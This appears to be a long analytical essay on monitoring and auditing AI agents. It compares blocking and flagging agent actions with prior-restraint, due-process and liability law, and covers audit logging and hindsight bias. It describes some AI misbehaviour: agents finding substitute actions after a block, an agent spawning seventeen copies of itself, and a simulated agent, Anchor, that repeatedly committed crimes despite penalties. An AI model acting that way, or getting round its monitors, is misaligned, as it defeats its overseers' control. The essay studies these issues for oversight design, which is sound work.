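For an AI agent, "never delete a shared branch" meets Schneider's conditions, but "finish the job the user asked for" does not. "Delete only what the user meant" is harder to classify. A wrong deletion breaks that rule at a definite step, but the monitor can observe only the steps, not what the user meant.

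The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to stop the event. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait longer than sixty seconds, because it cannot stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues build this into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can prevent an agent from emailing a customer but can only observe the customer's reply.

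Schneider also shows that extra blocking never violates a safety property. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces every looser version of it, and the strictest rule allows nothing to run. A monitor that blocks everything therefore gets a perfect score if evaluators count only the harmful actions that get through.

Many monitors are AI models that can estimate what a user meant or what an agent will do next. Schneider's theorem doesn't cover these monitors, because they use more than the steps the agent has taken so far. But their estimates can be wrong, so they will sometimes stop a harmless action or miss a harmful one.

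The objection about judging too early applies only to some rules. The effect of a deletion command is much easier to predict than the jurors' reactions in *Nebraska Press*, but the monitor usually lacks information about what the user authorized. A rule that doesn't depend on that information, such as a fixed spending limit, may require no guesswork. American law similarly allows parade permit requirements.

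In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) draws on Schneider for a rubric that sorts rules by when to enforce them. Under this rubric, software should intervene before an action only if it can observe the relevant event in advance, the rule is clear, the interruption is tolerable and later review would come too late. Rules that require ethical or social judgment are poor candidates for such intervention, as are rules against mistakes that people can correct later.

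Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. The agent may order only from approved vendors, and a person must approve purchases above €5,000. Both rules suit a check before the action, because the order states the vendor and the price. The company also wants the agent to rank suppliers fairly. Koch leaves that mainly to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions, because nobody can reduce fairness to a yes-or-no test on a single order. The EU court relied on much the same distinction when it refused to make platforms block content that needs an independent assessment.

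Koch argues for the rubric but has not tested it on working agents. It gives clear answers when its criteria agree. It is harder to apply when the harm would be permanent but the rule is vague, as with an email that might reveal something private. Koch would send ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person, which in practice means holding the action. This seems right as long as somebody is available to decide.

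### Procedure and missing evidence

When Emerson objected to the weak procedure of prior restraint, he assumed that the alternative was a criminal trial. An AI agent gets nothing like a trial whether its action is blocked or flagged. The reviewer of a flagged action may spend a minute on it and isn't necessarily more careful than the monitor. So weak procedure is a poor reason to prefer flagging to blocking.

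There is still good reason to tell users why a monitor stopped their work and to let them object. Software can do this much faster than the courts did for the promoter of *Hair*, though the quality of the explanation may vary. A monitor that applies a fixed rule can report exactly which condition the action failed, but Llansó and colleagues point out that complex machine-learning systems are difficult to explain.

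The last objection is that people can't see what a censor stops, and automated systems can be very bad in this respect. At the 2014 symposium, the law professor Yochai Benkler described an article on the website Techdirt that was the most linked-to post about two proposed anti-piracy laws. It disappeared from Google's search results for a month because someone had reported it for copyright infringement in a list of 1,000 links. Techdirt's Mike Masnick needed weeks to work out what had happened.

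A monitor on an agent can be less opaque, because it can record each blocked action in full, together with the user's request, for an auditor to read later. SpeechMap makes the related point that an AI model's refusal "announces itself" to the user, unlike a missing search result.

When a monitor blocks an action, no record can show what the action would have done. Operators therefore get better evidence about harmful actions the monitor missed than about harmless ones it blocked, and this will tend to push them toward stricter rules.

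An auditor can correct some of this bias by asking people. For example, a user can say which branches the agent should have deleted, which settles whether the block was wrong. It is harder to tell whether a blocked change to a hospital's booking system would have crashed it. The invisibility objection therefore holds in part, and most strongly for actions with uncertain effects.

### Where an agent differs from a speaker

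If an AI agent has no dignity interest in acting, Blasi's moral objection to licensing fails as far as the agent is concerned.

SpeechMap has a good reply to the objection that software has no dignity to protect. Printing presses had no dignity either, and licensing them left people free to speak in the town square. The doctrine against prior restraint arose anyway, because controlling the press meant controlling the people who needed it. As more people write with AI, a tool that refuses a subject makes it harder for them to write about that subject.

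The reply is strong if a monitor blocks a message that a user wanted to send to a newspaper, and weak if it blocks the deletion of a code branch. It also matters whether the user chose the monitor. Someone who turns on a monitor for their own agent has decided to be careful, so a block isn't an insult to them. A customer who can't adjust or remove the monitor has more reason to complain.

A blocked agent can also often reach the same goal another way. Schneider considers monitors that notify the program of a violation so that it can substitute an acceptable step, and AI agents are unusually good at finding substitutes, such as deleting only the local branches. A newspaper under a court order usually can't do this, because its story depends on the facts it is forbidden to print. False blocks should therefore be less harmful for agents than for speakers.

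But some tasks can be done in only one way. If the user wants to pay a particular invoice, paying a different one doesn't help. An agent that has misunderstood its user may also reach the same wrong result through a different action that the rules allow. The agent's flexibility then makes a correct block less useful, unless the rule covers the result and not just one command.

### One rule for millions of actions

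A licenser's mistakes affected the works on one desk, whereas a faulty rule in a monitor affects every agent that uses it. Scale makes an unnoticed error much worse and a noticed one much easier to fix. The number of false blocks that a faulty rule causes is roughly

n × f × T

where n is the number of harmless actions per day, f is the share that the rule wrongly blocks and T is the number of days until someone corrects it. With a million harmless actions a day and a rule that wrongly stops 0.2 percent of them, a correction after three days limits the damage to 6,000 false blocks. After ninety days there would be 180,000.

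A company can correct a monitor once for everybody, whereas licensers with different prejudices would each need to be corrected separately. The company can also run the new rule on recorded actions first to see what would change.

American courts face a similar problem with laws that forbid too much speech. Under the overbreadth doctrine, they can strike down a whole law because of its effect on other people's speech, even if the person challenging it could lawfully have been punished. Since *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), the law's overreach must be substantial compared with its legitimate uses. In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down only the invalid part of a law. Narrowing the rule is usually better for software too, because removing the whole monitor would also let through the actions it correctly blocks. An operator with good records can estimate how many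 false blocks a rule causes for each correct one, while a court often has to imagine the cases a law would reach.

The error is hard to notice because each user sees one small refusal and moves on. Averages can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. Llansó and colleagues warn that filters do worst on groups whose language is rare in the training data, and a monitor could fail in the same way on unusual kinds of work. Suppose one action in a thousand comes from such work and the monitor wrongly blocks a fifth of those. That adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of false blocks, so a company that tracks only the overall rate would probably miss the problem, even though the people affected would find their agents nearly unusable.

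## Can a sanction after the fact work on an AI agent?

The legal preference for punishing abuse over preventing speech assumes that the threat of punishment changes what people do. Economists reduce this assumption to a simple condition. A threat deters a person who weighs expected gains against expected losses if

p × s > g

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the person, s is the penalty and g is the gain from the act. Suppose a garage saves $200 by pouring old oil down a drain. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, a fine of $1,500 costs the garage $150 on average, so it keeps pouring. A fine of $2,500 would stop it, and so would a fine of $1,500 if inspectors caught one offender in five.

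An overview of law enforcement on FindLaw, a legal reference site, uses similar arithmetic to set the fine. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the best fine is $4,000. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people go ahead only if they gain more than others lose. In practice, a huge fine doesn't fully make up for a small chance of detection. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research on people in which certainty of getting caught deterred more than severity of punishment.

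The condition also assumes that whoever acts expects the penalty and will feel it. When an AI agent deletes the wrong branches, a company pays any fine, and the agent may have stopped running before anyone notices the loss. A penalty can therefore work through the people who build and run agents, or on an agent that itself responds to threats, though there is much better evidence that penalties work on people.

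### Liability or rules in advance?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability lets people act and makes them pay for the harm they cause, while regulation restricts them beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the actor could pay for the harm, whether the actor might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

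Liability has the advantage when the actor knows more than the authority. Shavell's later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), gives the example of an exposed live wire. If officials can't tell how likely anyone is to step on it, they can leave the precautions to the owner and impose a penalty if someone gets hurt. The advantage reverses if only officials know that an insecticide causes cancer, because users won't take precautions against a danger they don't know about.

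A company that runs an agent usually understands its own business better than a regulator does, which is a reason to hold the company liable. The same argument is weaker between an agent and its monitor. The agent may have read files that the monitor hasn't, but that is a reason to let it act first only if the threat of a penalty would make it use what it knows carefully.

Liability deters poorly when the possible harm is larger than everything the actor owns. An agent normally owns nothing, so deterrence depends on its operator's assets. Suppose a firm with $100,000 runs an agent that has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 million of damage to a hospital's records. The expected harm is $50,000, but the firm can lose only $100,000, so its own expected loss is $1,000. It would refuse to spend $10,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk. Insurance is of limited help, because the firm has less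 reason to buy it when part of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid.

Actors can also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to them, as often happens with food poisoning. A company that logs everything its own agents do can trace most of their mistakes. Tracing is much harder when agents from several companies work on one job.

Software differs most from Shavell's human examples in the cost of running each system. Courts deal only with the dangerous acts that end in harm, and he guesses that a system judging every dangerous act would have at least a thousand times as many cases. He also imagines a police officer sitting beside every driver to prevent bad turns, which he calls absurdly expensive. A monitor on an AI agent does nearly the same job as that officer and is cheap. This removes much of the cost argument for liability, although false blocks and delays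 are still drawbacks.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Regulators know too little to set exactly the right precautions, and liability is too weak when people can't pay or nobody sues them. Operators of agents have both problems, so liability is worth keeping for the actions a monitor lets through, even when it blocks others.

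### Punish the act or the harm?

Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by when they apply, and his 2003 chapter develops the idea. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can make the hotel pay for the damage after a fire.

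Punishing the act rather than the harm has an advantage when the offender has little money. In Shavell's example, an act brings a gain of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the gain, so the act is undesirable. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs has to reach 500 before its expected cost equals the gain, and someone with assets of 300 can't pay that. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself would deter the same person.

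If an AI agent tries to delete a code branch without authority, a preventive monitor would block the deletion. An operator could also respond to the act afterward by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete, even if a colleague had a spare copy of the branch. Liability for harm would begin only when somebody's work was lost. Responding to acts is unusually practical for AI agents because their logs can include near misses, which nobody records for most drivers.

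### Do agents respond to penalties?

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town based on an earlier project called Emergence World. Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour. Their instructions accurately described the enforcement to expect.

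One study simulated a town for three days, five times under each set of rules. When software blocked every crime in advance, there were none. With no enforcement, there were 191 crimes. When crimes were punished after a proven report, there were 267 if proof was uncertain and 260 if a signed record could prove every report that matched a crime.

These totals are misleading because one agent, Anchor, committed about 90 percent of the crimes in the study. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. The threat of punishment may have deterred them, though the numbers are small and vary a lot between runs. Punishment also had little chance to work, since victims had to report crimes at a police station and mostly didn't.

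A follow-up study let agents report from anywhere. The signed record then proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent for witnesses alone, and there were fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs of runs. But one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which was typically the agent's next turn.

Anchor was an odd test of deterrence because its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict". In its reasoning, it treated a report to the police as more conflict rather than a deterrent, so in terms of the formula, the penalty increased the gain. The obvious remedy was to rewrite the profile, which only the people running the town could do. Two of the three researchers also designed the record-keeping protocol that the study tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published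 every run.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Law in Silico*, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention, agents chose crime less often in single decisions when they expected harsher punishment. In another experiment, a market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports more encouraging results for penalties in a simulated market where AI merchants could make false claims. The researchers told one merchant to lie as much as the rules allowed. A reputation penalty that grew with every excess complaint roughly halved the damage, compared with a penalty that applied only after complaints crossed a threshold. But the merchant misjudged the limit and still lied very often, so the penalty probably worked mainly by driving customers away.

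### What can an audit achieve?

An audit can lead to several responses, which affect different parties. Making a developer or operator pay is ordinary deterrence. They have money to lose and expect to stay in business, so the threat can lead them to choose better monitors or give agents fewer permissions. The threat affects the agent only through those choices.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions limits what it can do, whether or not it cares about losing them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a broad version of this, in which every agent needs a valid digital credential linked to a legal person. If the credential expires, or the agent goes too long without checking in, every participating system refuses to deal with it.

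Retraining is the closest an AI agent comes to learning from punishment. The developer uses the failure to train a new version, which may then behave differently everywhere. The correction can also be too narrow. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares the problem to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room and then finding that it thinks the bedroom is allowed. An operator that doesn't train its own models can still change the agent's instructions, which is quicker and would have helped with Anchor.

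Compensation doesn't affect the agent, but it matters most to the victim and also helps the auditor, because people who can collect damages have a reason to report the harm. Shavell considers this a major strength of private lawsuits. Victims often know things that officials would otherwise have to spend money to discover, such as which files disappeared and what they were worth.

### Whose duty is it?

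If people are to pay for the harm an agent causes, courts need a rule for deciding when they are responsible. Under negligence law, someone who carelessly causes harm is usually liable only if the harm was foreseeable. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange way an agent caused an injury.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should resist this defense. It blames these systems' unpredictability on developers who chose accuracy and efficiency over models people can understand. That is only partly fair, since no developer knows how to build an equally capable model whose workings are fully clear. But the recommendation doesn't depend entirely on blame, because developers are still better placed than victims to reduce the risk.

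The article proposes that courts use clear categories that favor victims to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness caused the injury. The proposal covers personal injury, so it would do little for a programmer who lost a week's work.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a company founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff and leaves them unsupervised. An employer is often liable for an employee's wrongs, but the agents aren't legal persons. This makes it harder to hold the founder responsible for what they do on their own, even if the same conduct by a human would be a crime.

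Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose one answer, called Law-Following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that, under this proposal, the law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights. Developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, so that nobody could use them as "AI henchmen". The proposal combines advance approval of an agent's design with sanctions after the fact.

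*The Law-Following AI Framework* supports the aim but doubts that developers can simply build in obedience to the law, because the behavior of trained models doesn't reduce to fixed rules. This makes it very hard to guarantee that an agent will act legally, but training could still make illegal actions much rarer. If it does, most of the benefit comes before the agent acts, and the sanction afterwards mainly gives developers a reason to train agents well.

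### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who agrees to let an AI agent improve the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because someone or something has used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

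The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links every action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals that a penalty could affect. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary schemes to be enough, because people who might be liable have a reason to keep even the thin link weak.

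Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity by comparing AI agents to employees. Suppose the law could punish Walmart when an employee attacked someone, but never the employee. Walmart can't watch everyone all the time, but the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Similarly, AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews, so Arbel and colleagues want a penalty that reaches the agent.

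One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and sign its actions with a secure certificate. A fine would leave the agents with fewer resources for their goals, giving them a reason to obey the law and to keep out careless or disloyal agents. The certificate would also link each action to the human owners.

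The argument is coherent, and the experiment with Anchor doesn't refute it. Arbel and colleagues expect a penalty to restrain an agent only if it gets in the way of the agent's goal, and Anchor's goal was conflict. But their plan requires agents that have lasting goals, need resources and understand how a fine would affect them. A coding agent that runs for an hour and misreads a request meets few of these conditions. Its mistake is also not a calculated risk, so a larger fine would help only if it led someone to make the agent more careful. For most agents that companies use today, the thin link to an owner seems more urgent and is much easier to build.

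### What evidence does an audit need?

Any of these responses requires proof of what happened. Nian and colleagues break a sound audit into five questions: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log with thousands of entries can still leave any of these questions unanswered. For example, if it records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the results, an auditor knows little more than that a query took place.

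A single missing field in a log can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Suppose a user must approve every deletion, but the log has no place to record approvals. The correct verdict on each deletion is then "undecidable", and logging more deletions won't change that. Nian and colleagues prove this as a general result about record formats. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that an operator has to decide which rules to audit before the agent starts work.

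It is easy to lose track of who is responsible when agents delegate. In one example, an agent hands a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records only the second agent's request. An auditor who relied on the log would blame the second agent and might never find out who started the task or why the second agent used that tool.

The record must also be hard to alter. The weakest kind is an ordinary file that anyone with access can edit. A stronger kind links each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures go further and let an outsider check the record without trusting the company that kept it, which matters when the company may be liable for what the record contains.

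Auditors can't fully reconstruct all this later. When Nian and colleagues removed the usual logs, they recovered only some of the information about responsibility, so the operator has to make the record while the agent acts. In the researchers' tests, a gate that checked each action and saved a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to go without one.

### Judging after the outcome is known

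Even with a complete record, an auditor who knows how things turned out may judge the action unfairly. The legal scholar William Stuntz described this problem in police searches in *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991). American police generally need "probable cause" to search, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A judge considers their reasons before the search if they apply for a warrant, but if they search without one, usually only when the defendant tries to keep the evidence out of court. By then the judge knows that the police found, for example, drugs in a car, and finds it hard to conclude that they had no good reason to look.

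Stuntz also worried that officers would adjust their story to fit what they had found. A warrant application prevents this by recording their reasons before the search. An agent's log can likewise record its reasons before it acts, whereas knowledge of the damage may shape an explanation the agent writes afterward.

Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect of knowing the outcome in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding near a drawbridge. Another group got the same background, learned that a flood had happened, and was asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. In the first group, 24 percent said the city should pay, while 57 percent of the second group called the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

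Judges may be less swayed by hindsight when they apply a familiar legal test. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked about 900 American judges to rule on probable cause in hypothetical searches, and the rulings were much the same whether or not the judges knew what the search had found. Most people who review flagged actions have no comparable training, and the rules they apply may be much newer and vaguer.

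Hindsight can make an auditor of AI agents too harsh or too lenient. After a disaster, a reasonable action will look reckless, and so will the monitor's decision to allow it. If a reckless deletion happens to destroy nothing important, the auditor may excuse it. People complain about disasters far more often than about lucky escapes, so audits that start from complaints will tend to be too harsh and push operators toward blocking too much. Audits of randomly chosen flagged actions will more often be too lenient, because most of those actions will have ended well.

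An operator can reduce the bias by showing the reviewer only the part of the record that existed when the agent acted. The reviewer decides whether the action was acceptable, writes down the reasons, and only then learns what happened. The outcome is still useful for calculating compensation and estimating how often similar actions go wrong.

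## When does the law allow someone to be stopped first, or to act first and answer later?

In the United States, newspapers can normally print a story without anyone's permission, while police normally need a warrant from a judge to search a home. An emergency can reverse either rule. A court may stop a newspaper from revealing where a troopship is, and police who hear someone destroying evidence behind a door may break in without a warrant.

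Two kinds of emergency can arise with AI agents. An agent that is usually free to act may propose something so dangerous that a monitor should stop it before anyone has asked the user. In the other kind, an agent that usually needs approval faces a danger that will cause harm before the reviewer returns. The law can excuse a person for stopping someone else's action in an emergency or for acting without approval, but it sets different conditions for each.

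### Which publications may a court stop?

In *Near v. Minnesota*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed some exceptions to the rule against prior restraint. In wartime, a government may stop people from obstructing military recruitment or from publishing the sailing dates of transport ships or the location of troops. It may also act against obscene publications and incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force.

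These exceptions have different grounds. Courts allow some restraints on obscenity because they hold that the First Amendment doesn't protect it, so the decision depends on what kind of material it is. A ship's sailing date is ordinary, true information, and the only reason to suppress it is what an enemy might do with it. Most actions by AI agents are more like publishing a sailing date. Deleting files, for example, is a normal action that is dangerous only in some circumstances.

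In 1971, the Supreme Court had to decide how dangerous a publication must be before the government could stop it. *The New York Times* had begun printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page government history of American policy in Vietnam. Two days later, the government got a court order to stop it, and *The Washington Post* then started its own series. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three.

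The Court's joint opinion was short, and all nine justices wrote separately, so the tests lawyers quote come from individual justices. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like danger to a transport ship already at sea. The government had argued only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. He would have required the same proof even for a temporary order that gives the judges time to read the documents. Under his rule, a monitor could not hold an action just because it looked odd.

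Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. He agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he couldn't say that disclosing any of them would surely do such damage. Justice White, who joined Stewart's opinion, was confident that publication would do substantial harm but still voted to let the newspapers publish. Under this test, a court must sometimes allow a publication that it expects to be harmful.

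White also doubted that an order would work, because the newspapers had already printed part of the material and many unauthorized people had copies. He pointed out that the government could still prosecute the newspapers later if they had broken a criminal law.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a judge decided that a magazine article did meet the standard. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order to stop it.

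In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were about events at least three years old. Congress had also passed a law against disclosing nuclear weapons data, whereas no statute had authorized the order against the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case.

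Warren's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would do serious but correctable damage to the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct.

Warren was right that it matters which mistakes can be corrected. But the argument also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and he never estimated that. Without an estimate, a judge could stop almost anything that made a nuclear war very slightly more likely. Warren said the article met Stewart's test, yet his findings were mostly about what it "could" do, the kind of prediction Brennan had rejected. A country getting the bomb a few years early is also a much less immediate danger than a submarine waiting for a troopship.

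The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the order because the secret was already public. Officials had declassified two government reports by mistake, and for several years anyone could read them in a library at Los Alamos. Warren refused in June because he couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist had seen the reports, and he found recent press articles on the subject too vague to matter.

On September 16 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a California computer programmer's letter about the bomb. The government dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The editor of *The Progressive* said the case had cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that criminal charges were still possible. The magazine published Morland's article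 in November, and no appeals court ruled on whether Warren had been right to stop it.

The order delayed one magazine by more than six months, and Warren had argued that time can matter a great deal with such weapons. But it couldn't stop others from finding or working out the same information. If we add White's doubt about the Pentagon Papers to Brennan's and Stewart's tests, a court may stop a publication only when the harm would be grave, nearly certain, immediate and irreparable, and the order would prevent it.

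### Seizing first and holding the hearing later

Outside speech law, officials can often act first on much weaker grounds. In October 1906, health inspectors in Chicago told a cold storage company to hand over forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food at once. When the company refused, the inspectors shut down its whole business and threatened to arrest anyone who moved goods in or out.

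In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry at issue would keep for three months in cold storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, holding that officials may destroy unfit food without a hearing because the owner can sue them afterwards. In that lawsuit, the inspectors' opinion isn't binding, and they have to convince a jury that the food was bad.

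Justice Peckham considered leaving the barrels alone until a hearing. Someone would have to guard the poultry so that the company didn't sell it in the meantime. A guard would cost money and might fail, and the hearing could drag on. The company's lawyer objected that destroying the poultry also destroyed the evidence the owner would need in court. Making the officials prove their case answers part of this objection, though a jury that can't examine the birds may take the inspectors' word.

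Peckham's reasons for not waiting are much weaker for software. No one has to guard a held command, and it stays the same while a reviewer looks at it. Unless the user needs the result quickly, the review can usually take place before the command runs.

Congress gave federal inspectors a similar power over surface mines in 1977. Five years earlier, a coal-waste dam had collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The law required an inspector to stop a mine at once if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. For a less serious violation, the inspector gave the operator a reasonable time to fix it and stopped the mine only if the operator missed the deadline.

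Under the law, a danger is imminent if people can reasonably expect it to cause serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. A crack that could bring down a dam within a week is an imminent danger if the repair takes a month, but not if it takes a day. The same definition works well for AI agents. An agent that slowly fills a disk with useless files is an emergency only if the disk will be full before somebody can clear it.

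Mine operators in Virginia challenged the law, and a lower court agreed that it gave inspectors too much discretion. One company had won appeals against three of the inspectors' orders, but only after suffering significant losses. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the inspectors' power. It took the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeals worked, though it said a pattern of abuse might be different. Three reversals prove little either way, because the opinion doesn't compare them with the total number of orders. The Court also said that when only property is at stake, the owner needs only a hearing at some stage.

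### When must the hearing come first?

The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court considered a man whose disability benefits had stopped. Officials had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing in person before the payments ended. The Court weighed:

- how much the decision affects the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to get it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help
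- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard

Eldridge lost mainly because the government would pay him everything it owed if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. Eldridge's disability benefits didn't depend on need, so the Court expected most recipients to have other income or support, which was somewhat optimistic about people who can't work.

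In *Mathews*, the Court in effect asked how much of the harm from a wrongful restraint can be recovered later. If a monitor wrongly holds an invoice that isn't due for two weeks, the business can pay it the next day and lose nothing, but if it wrongly holds a bid in an auction that closes in ten minutes, releasing the bid after the auction won't restore the lost chance to win.

*Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) shows how independent evidence can replace a hearing beforehand. State police arrested Richard Homar, a police officer at a Pennsylvania state university, in a drug raid and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he had no right to a hearing before the suspension. A separate police force had found good reason to charge him, so the suspension wasn't arbitrary. The justices added that a short delay could help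 an employee, because the employer would have better information by the time of the hearing.

Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week, but the university didn't hear Homar's side until more than two weeks later. The Court sent that part of the case back to the lower courts, noting that the risk of a mistake had risen sharply once the charges were dropped. The same applies to a monitor that blocks an agent because a security service has listed a website as malicious. When the service removes the site from its list, the block is no longer justified, and someone needs to review it without waiting for a complaint.

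### Why does speech get more protection than property?

Much of the difference depends on whether money can make up for a mistake. Chicago could pay for good poultry that it destroyed in error, and Homar eventually received his back pay at a police officer's rate, but no payment can make up for voters missing an article they should have read before an election.

Officials' motives are also more suspect when they stop speech. Justice Douglas wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that the main purpose of the First Amendment was to stop governments from suppressing embarrassing information. A food inspector rarely gains anything by destroying wholesome chickens, although one bribed by a competitor might.

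The facts are usually easier to check, too. An inspector can open a barrel and smell the poultry, but a judge has to guess how foreign governments will react to a newspaper article.

The line between speech and other conduct isn't always clear. White noted in the same case that federal agencies often order employers and businesses to stop making certain statements, and that courts can forbid a newspaper to print someone else's copyrighted work. He thought these orders were very different from an order that protects information about the government.

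Most actions by AI agents are more like those in the poultry and mining cases, and the tests from the Pentagon Papers case would be far too strict for them. Messages that carry a user's own speech are the exception, and a monitor should need a much better reason to stop one.

However, the Court let Chicago's inspectors act first because the owner could make them pay for a mistake, and that condition is often missing with AI agents. A user whose agent loses an hour to a false block probably gets no compensation. The property cases therefore support quick blocking by a business that monitors its own agent and bears the loss itself, but they give less support to a company that blocks its customers' agents without compensating them.

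### An agent that deletes backups

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent finds 400 backups of the customer database that are more than ninety days old and proposes to delete all of them. They cost $12 a day to keep.

Under Brennan's test, the monitor would have to allow this deletion. The deletion is immediate, but the harm is neither certain nor immediate. It happens only if somebody later needs an old copy, perhaps because a software error damaged some customers' records four months ago and nobody has noticed yet. The chance of that may be only 1 or 2 percent.

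Under *Mathews*, the monitor should stop the command and ask. The company's interest in deleting the backups tonight is worth about $12. The risk of a mistake is considerable, because "reduce our storage costs" doesn't clearly include destroying every old backup. A safeguard would also be easy, since one question to the person who runs the database would settle the matter.

The answer depends on small details, such as whether the storage service keeps deleted files for a month before erasing them, as some do. If it does, the monitor can let the deletion run and flag it, provided somebody reads the flag within the month. The agent gets its work done, and the company can still recover the backups.

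If the storage service is already scheduled to erase the backups an agent is trying to erase, blocking the agent won't save them, just as the order against *The Progressive* could not keep the information secret after the *Press Connection* had published it. The monitor needs to alert somebody who can change the schedule.

Waiting can also have worse consequences than a $12 cost. If a privacy law requires the company to erase the old records by midnight, holding the deletion until morning could put the company in breach. The monitor would need to reach someone that evening, and a message that explains the deadline is much more likely to get a quick answer than a general warning about a large deletion.

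### Searching without a warrant

The usual rule is reversed for searches. A warrant is a form of prior approval, and courts presume that searching a home without one is unreasonable. Police can overcome that presumption in exigent circumstances, which are emergencies that make it reasonable not to wait for a judge, such as the need to stop someone from destroying evidence.

*Kentucky v. King* (2011) dealt with emergencies that the police themselves create. Officers smelled marijuana outside an apartment, knocked loudly and announced who they were. They then heard noises that sounded to them like people destroying evidence, so they kicked in the door and found drugs. Nobody inside had any reason to destroy evidence until the police knocked, so there might have been no emergency if the officers had quietly gone to get a warrant.

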